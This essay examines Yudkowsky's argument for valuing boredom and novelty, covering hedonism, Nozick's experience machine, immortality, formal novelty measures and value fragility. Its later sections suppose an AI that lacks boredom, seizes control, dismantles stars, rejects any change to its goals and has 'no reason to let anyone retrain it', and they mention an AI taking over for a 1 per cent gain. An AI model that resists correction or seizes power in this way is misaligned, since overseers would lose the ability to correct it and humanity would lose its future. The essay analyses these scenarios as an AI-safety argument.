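Some of Yudkowsky's readers wouldn't object to replaying the best moment forever. A commenter on *In Praise of Boredom* saw no reason not to collapse into orgasmium once people had met their other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. A reader of *Complex Novelty* was more horrified by the idea of spending eternity, like Sisyphus, proving theorems that made life no easier than by orgasmium. Yudkowsky's revulsion at the blob on the pillow gives these readers no reason to change their minds, because they have considered the same image and don't share his reaction.

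*Utopic Nightmares* makes the hedonist case at greater length. It argues that boredom was useful because it drove discovery, but that new technology may eventually benefit people too little to make up for the happiness they are missing. They could then remove boredom, or let each person control when to feel it. A commenter replied that living in a steady state is morally equivalent to death. The author asked whether the commenter would accept the thrill of discovery directly if real discoveries ran out. The commenter said no, and that death would be preferable.

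*Against Against Boredom*, a reply to the post, uses a toy model to explain what would be wrong with the edit. In the model, an agent's well-being at time t is V, the number of future states it can still reach. Its feelings depend on whether V is rising or falling:

$$R_t = V_t - V_{t-1} + c$$

The constant c determines how the agent feels when nothing changes. For humans c is negative, so being stuck is unpleasant. An engineer could make c positive, and a stuck agent would then feel endless bliss, but V would be no higher than before. According to the post, deleting boredom is wrong because it improves how people feel without improving their well-being.

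A hedonist would answer that R is the well-being, so raising c is the kindest thing anyone could do. The model has a second problem even for people who accept V. The pain of being stuck is useful because it drives the agent to look for something better, so once V is as high as it can go, the pain achieves nothing. *Utopic Nightmares* predicts that future people will understand their minds well enough to know when they have reached that point. A commenter thought that the only way to find out is to move away and look. This part of the model treats boredom as a means to other things, whereas Yudkowsky says that people want novelty for itself.

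Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is a more famous challenge to hedonism. The machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse, partly because they want to do things and not just experience doing them. But unlike replaying one moment forever, the machine can supply endless variety. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Scope Insensitivity*, who wanted to understand how the universe works, considered giving that up for a virtual reality with a constant feeling of discovering deep truths, because it might bring a billion times as much pleasure. A person could refuse that offer out of concern for truth and still have no objection to repetition.

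Surveys suggest that some refusals have more to do with attachment to one's present life. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay. The figure was 50 per cent when he told them they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87 per cent when he told them they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail. Dan Weijers reported in 2014 that 84 per cent of people refused the machine in a version like Nozick's. When he asked people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in one, they were almost evenly split. In 2018 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven found that 29 per cent would plug in, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences.

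The same bias could explain some of the horror at Peer. In a comparable test for boredom, researchers would tell people that they had never been bored and had always been happy repeating one experience, then ask whether they wanted a taste for novelty installed. These surveys didn't include that question, and even if they had, a popular answer would not show which life was better for the person living it.

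Bostrom is more sympathetic to bliss than Nozick. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* treats safe wireheading as the worst case in a solved world, and reports that Bostrom urges readers not to reject it by reflex. In another review of the book, Hammerton (2024) writes that Bostrom thinks intense pleasure and "artificial purpose" (challenges designed by AI) could make up for a loss of meaning. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these against what is lost.

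Readers of the blog review had a similar disagreement. One argued that purposelessness is only an emotion, so engineers could make future minds find everything purposeful. Another Astral Codex Ten commenter compared this to Nietzsche's Last Man, who, as the commenter put it, "invents happiness" by defining unhappiness away. Both could agree that the edited minds would be happy. They disagree about step 1, so describing those minds in more detail won't settle it.

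### Would there be enough new things to do?

The case for keeping boredom is much weaker if novelty runs out. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that in an endless life it would. His example, from a play by Karel Čapek, is Elina Makropulos, whose father tested an elixir of life on her. At 342 she is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. Williams thought that people go on living because of what he called categorical desires, which give them a reason to be alive at all. An immortal whose character stays the same will eventually satisfy or exhaust those desires. If her character changes enough to give her new ones, it isn't clear that the person who benefits is still her.

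1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the obvious reply, that some desires may be inexhaustible. A scientist who wants to know how the universe works might never finish. John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, gave a different reply in 1994, arguing that Williams had overlooked repeatable pleasures, such as good food, sex and music, which people can enjoy again and again. On his view, as summarised by Against Professional Philosophy (2020), these pleasures have to be suitably spaced out, and repeating them mechanically would spoil them. Fischer therefore partly supports Yudkowsky against Williams, but the pleasures he describes return without teaching anyone anything, like the strawberries that taste good again after six months.

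Experiments suggest that people underrate such pleasures. The psychologist Ed O'Brien ran seven studies with 3,356 people in total, published in 2019 as *Enjoy It Again*. People went through a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy doing it again, while others did it again. The second time was usually less enjoyable than the first, but better than people predicted, partly because they noticed things they had missed. So a second viewing still offers some novelty, which makes it very different from making a 162,329th table leg. The studies show that people give up on some experiences too early, but they don't show that any experience stays good forever.

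Yudkowsky answers the worry that fun will run out by arguing that the supply of challenges grows with intelligence as well as with skill. A smarter mind uses up a given kind of fun sooner, but more kinds are open to it. Humans can enjoy a Rubik's Cube, and he would bet that no chimpanzee could. The number of problems a mind of size N can represent grows as 2^N. Even if the number worth doing grew only as N², he thinks there would be far more than anyone could finish before wanting a larger mind.

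Yudkowsky uses the Busy Beaver problem to argue that deep insights might never run out. The problem is to find the most steps a simple idealised computer with N internal states can take before it stops. The answers for one to four states are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The answer for five states is 47,176,870, which was only a conjecture when he wrote. An online collaboration proved it in 2024. No single procedure can find the answer for every N, so there will always be cases that existing methods can't handle. Yudkowsky calls this suggestive but not conclusive, and he expects readers to object that studying slightly larger machines until the end of time doesn't sound like an adventure. One commenter couldn't see why the nth arbitrary mathematical problem was any better than the nth table leg. The commenter also worried that once people could copy insights from one another, only discoveries new to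 everyone would still be fun.

Growing a larger mind also again raises Williams's question of whether the person who benefits is still you. In *The Immortal's Dilemma* (The Splintered Mind, 2015), Schwitzgebel concludes that an endless life offers either repetition with forgetting or an unlimited series of ever stranger experiences, and he doubts that you should care about the being who has them. A life of a few million years might avoid both, since it need not exhaust anything, but the dilemma becomes harder to escape as the life gets longer.

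In *Taking Stock of the Risks of Life Without Death*, Gorman considers an especially bad kind of boredom, in which a person correctly believes she has nothing worthwhile left to do. She might escape it by finding endless projects that suit her, or by returning to old ones after forgetting them, but whether she can depends on traits she probably can't assess in advance. Deleting the boredom would make her content without giving her anything worthwhile to do. But by the values she has now, she might still prefer contented repetition to misery or death. So someone who cares about novelty can refuse to have her boredom deleted while there are still new things worth doing, and accept it if those run out.

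## What the argument implies for specifying a good future

A person can refuse to have her boredom deleted, but the designers of a powerful AI might leave boredom out of its values by accident. In "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human values in detail, including the standards by which people revise their values. One of his examples is a mind with nearly all human values except the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It spends the rest of time "replaying a single highly optimized experience", using everything it can reach in the universe.

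In a 2011 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky described an AI that has "everything but boredom". It takes stars apart for raw materials and builds civilizations of minds that relive the most exciting moment possible. He grants that the moment would be well worth having once. A LessWrong commenter suggested that the AI would instead pick the most valuable moment, judged by every human value except novelty.

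A toy calculation shows how a single omission could do so much damage. Suppose there are a million kinds of good experience, and an AI divides a fixed stock of resources, R, among them, giving $x_i$ to kind i. People want variety, so for them each kind has diminishing returns. The AI values every extra unit as much as the last:

$$V_{\text{people}} = \sum_i v_i\sqrt{x_i} \qquad\qquad V_{\text{AI}} = \sum_i v_i x_i$$

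Let v be 10 for the best kind and 9.99 for each of the others. The AI agrees with people about how good every kind is, but it maximizes its own score by spending everything on the best one. People would score that future at 10√R and an even split at about 9,990√R, so the AI achieves roughly a thousandth of what was possible.

The damage also depends on how hard the AI optimizes. The even split scores 99.9 per cent of the maximum by the AI's own measure, so an AI that accepted 99.9 per cent might have chosen it. Only an AI that requires the full maximum has to give up the variety.

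Finally, nobody is left who wants to correct the result. The AI judges any proposal to make it capable of boredom by its existing goal, and rejects it for the same reason a person would refuse a pill that made her love titanium cubes. The minds it has created are enjoying the best moment there is, so they don't complain. Like the cheesecake eater, the AI may know that humans would object and still not care.

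### Why not add a term for novelty?

The obvious fix, rewarding the AI for variety, requires someone to define what counts as a different kind of experience. If changing the colour of the wallpaper is enough, the AI can make a million versions of its favourite moment, each with a different shade of wallpaper. In the toy calculation, it would now apply the square roots correctly but miscount the kinds of experience. People would count all million versions as one kind and still score the future at 10√R.

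The philosopher William MacAskill discusses a similar problem in *The Saturation View: some responses*. In Scott Alexander's story "Answer to Job", God says that two people whose experience is entirely blissful are one person, so making an exact copy adds nothing. MacAskill points out that, under this rule, a copy with a slightly different background colour would add almost the full value of a new life. The best future would then consist of an enormous number of nearly identical lives.

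Requiring bigger differences doesn't solve the problem. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that the digits of pi and constantly changing static don't repeat, and nobody wants a universe full of either. A reward for learning would exclude static, but an AI could collect that reward repeatedly by wiping a mind's memory and letting it relearn the same thing.

Rewarding the feeling of novelty is worse. Another example in "Value is Fragile" is a mind that has the feelings humans enjoy most, whether or not they are about anything real. Like someone in Nozick's experience machine, it feels that it has made an important discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. Yudkowsky also describes the reverse, an AI that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them. He isn't sure such a mind is possible, but the possibility is why a novelty term would not be enough without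 consciousness, which he lists beside boredom in *In Praise of Boredom*.

The most developed attempt at a formal novelty term is in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill based on joint work with Christian Tarsney. MacAskill imagines all possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel, with similar kinds close together. Each good experience lights up its own point and the area around it. An experience adds less value if its area is already bright, so near-copies soon add little, even if they differ in small details such as the colour of the wallpaper.

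In a simplified version, the wheel has nine cells. Each experience lights its own cell and the cells next to it, and a cell that receives an amount x of light contributes x/(x + 1) to the value of the world. A world with only one kind of experience can light at most six cells, so its value stays below 6 however many copies it contains, while a varied world can approach 9. In the full theory, each experience lights only a tiny part of the wheel, so a world of copies would do far worse.

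This handles the wallpaper, provided someone can say how far apart any two experiences are. MacAskill says that readers shouldn't take the distances too literally for now, and leaves open whether they could rest on some independent notion of similarity. He defends the theory partly by saying that people should choose the distances to fit their considered judgments about which variety is worth having. That may be reasonable for a philosopher comparing imaginary worlds, but it is less help to someone programming an AI, because the AI lacks those judgments.

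### A trillion people with one moment each

Suppose an AI creates a trillion people and gives each of them the same best possible moment once. Nobody repeats anything, so a preference for novelty within one's own life gives no reason to object. Anyone who thinks this is a poor use of the universe must also want variety across lives. The minds in Yudkowsky's interview all repeat the same moment, which makes it easy to overlook the difference between repetition within a life and repetition across lives.

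In 2009 Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, raised a difficulty for this wish. He asked readers how much they would pay to see a film once and to see it 100 times, and how much to save one stranger and to save 100. In both cases, most people's answers grow more slowly than the numbers. We call this boredom when it concerns films and scope insensitivity, a failure to care more when more is at stake, when it concerns strangers. Yudkowsky treasures boredom but regards scope insensitivity as an error. Dai thought both were more likely to be adaptations, since the brain easily multiplies by eight in other contexts.

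One possible reason to treat them differently is that the hundredth viewing gives the viewer less than the first, while the hundredth stranger has as much to lose as anyone. But the trillion people are like the strangers in this respect, because each of them gets the whole moment. One of MacAskill's readers made the same point by imagining being told that a good experience didn't count because a clone had already had it last week. The reader would answer that it was still good.

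MacAskill replies that most people would choose a varied life for themselves over endless repetition of their best moment, even if they could never get bored. If ethics should be impartial between people, he thinks, we should judge a world as if we were going to live all the lives in it, and we would want those to be varied too. A commenter objected that people judge their own lives by how the parts fit together, and that this makes less sense for a universe of strangers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from the identical world to the varied one makes somebody worse off and nobody better off. MacAskill accepts this, and says the same is true of any view on which art or nature has value apart from its benefit to people. His argument should therefore persuade few people except those who think the boundaries between people don't matter much.

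Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences or one. If they have one, the trillion identical moments amount to a single moment, and even someone who doesn't care about variety would agree that the AI has wasted nearly all its resources. Bostrom argues that they have two. The question matters most for pain, since if copying a suffering brain added no suffering, there would seem to be no moral objection to doing it. He also argues that unreliable hardware could produce a fractional number of identical experiences.

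If Bostrom is right, a trillion copies of a moment contain about a trillion times as much happiness as one, so counting experiences correctly won't give an AI a reason to avoid making copies. Its designers would have to decide that variety across lives matters, which many thoughtful people deny.

### How narrow is the target?

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has objected that the cases in "Value is Fragile" are fairly unusual examples of getting values slightly wrong, because each removes one value completely. It also doesn't seem very hard to specify a universe much better than one that replays a single experience.

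The toy calculation partly supports her. Suppose the AI values variety too weakly, raising each $x_i$ to the power 0.99 where people would use 0.5. It then gives the best kind of experience only about 10 per cent more resources than each of the others, and people lose almost nothing, whereas they would lose nearly everything if the AI had no taste for variety at all. The same mistake would concentrate resources much more if some kinds of experience were far better than others.

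The size of the loss also depends on how much people care about variety. If their own power were 0.9, the single-experience future would be worth about a quarter of the best one. That would still be an enormous loss, but it would leave more than "almost nothing of worth".

In 2024 Carlsmith distinguished several claims that people often conflate when they call value fragile. One is that two agents with slightly different values, each optimizing very hard, will produce futures that the other finds nearly worthless. Another is that people with slightly different psychologies would still disagree after careful reflection, which could be false even if the first claim were true. Carlsmith also asks whether real AIs will optimize that hard. He suspects that fragility seems more likely when people imagine AIs that want paperclips than when they imagine an AI with a slightly distorted idea of being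 helpful and honest.

Yudkowsky separates the question of whether an AI would seize power from the boredom argument, which is about what happens afterwards. An AI that could take over easily might do so for a 1 per cent improvement, even if it thought a world run by humans was 99 per cent as good as possible.

Carlsmith also doubts that putting many AIs in charge would help by itself, since a universe divided among makers of paperclips, staples and thumbtacks is no better than one full of paperclips. In the boredom case, though, each AI's favourite moment is worth having once. A million AIs that repeated a million different moments would create something close to the even split, but if they all had the same favourite, they would create no more variety than a single AI would. MacAskill worries about a similar outcome, in which people each pursue the best life for themselves and all end up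 living the same one.

Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the target is narrow in *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025). They suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a world of happy, free clones could fall far short because it lacks diversity. Their toy model has five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03, and three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, but the best one in a thousand are worth more than about 0.48.

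This result depends largely on multiplying the factors. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0 on diversity is worth 0 if we multiply the scores and 0.8 if we average them. So the model shows what fragility would look like, but we would accept it only if we already believed that other goods can't make up for a lack of diversity.

Moorhouse and MacAskill take the claim that one future has more than twice the value of another to mean that a 50 per cent chance of the better future, with extinction otherwise, is preferable to the worse one for certain. If the replayed moment holds a thousandth of the possible value, a 1 in 500 chance of a varied future and a 499 in 500 chance of extinction would be better than guaranteed bliss for everyone. Some people who dislike the replay will accept that conclusion, but others may find that they only meant the replay would be a disappointing outcome.

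A good future could be a narrow target without being varied. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if value adds up across the universe, there is probably one most efficient way to turn resources into value, and the best future repeats it as often as possible. On that view, a varied future would waste most of its potential. Leaving boredom out of an AI's goals would be a catastrophe on Yudkowsky's view but close to a requirement on this one, so designers have no choice that is safe on both.

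MacAskill would make the target narrower still. If the saturation view is right, even people with a normal sense of boredom could miss most of the possible value, because they might fill the future with joyful and very different human lives but no alien or artificial forms of life.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* opposes any attempt to calculate the best future. It defends variety with John Stuart Mill's idea of "experiments in living", in which people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways. This makes variety a means to discovery, so the argument would no longer apply if people ever had nothing left to discover. Until then, it is a good reason not to give an AI a definition of novelty that nobody can later revise.

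### When an AI learns its values from us

In 2009 it was natural to imagine programmers writing a utility function by hand and forgetting to include a value such as boredom. Developers now train language models on vast amounts of human writing, then adjust them using feedback on their answers. Boredom is hard to leave out of that material. A model that has read millions of complaints about dull jobs and repetitive films can predict very well what people will find monotonous.

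John David Pressman, who builds language-model agents, argued in 2025 that AIs trained this way could keep much of what we value. He points out that once a model has repeated a word, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, so a working agent needs some mechanism to break out of loops. He thinks boredom may be much the same mechanism acting over longer periods. He gives about a 90 per cent chance that AI successors would have a kind of boredom worth having. He says that deliberately engineering our replacement by such successors would be an atrocity. But if they did kill us and settle the universe, he guesses their future would have 70 per cent of the value of ours.

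These numbers are personal guesses. The point about loops has the same weakness as Tyler's argument, because an agent can avoid getting stuck and still not mind repeating something that works. Pressman's argument from human culture is stronger, since a model could pick up our taste for novelty from that culture. But a model can predict what bores people without sharing the preference, and its training may reward something else.

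Feedback is weak here because a rater usually judges one answer, or compares two, and can't see the answers other users get. If most raters like the same answer best, training will push the model towards giving it to everybody. Each user gets a good answer once, much as each of the trillion people gets the best moment once.

Liwei Jiang and colleagues measured something like this in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025). They asked 25 language models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. The 1,250 answers fell into two main groups, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Over a wider set of open-ended prompts, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 (where 1 means identical) in 79 per cent of cases. The researchers also collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each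 example, and found that automated judges matched people's ratings less well where people's tastes differed.

This is only an analogy to Yudkowsky's scenario. The models were answering short requests, and nothing suggests that they were pursuing a goal of filling the world with one thing. The study also doesn't show how much of the sameness came from feedback and how much from the training text. Still, the models were trained on human writing, much of it varied, and produced very little variety when nobody asked for it. The researchers found the problem by comparing thousands of answers, and developers can respond by changing the training. In "Value is Fragile" it is too late for that, because the AI already controls the future and has no reason to let anyone retrain it.
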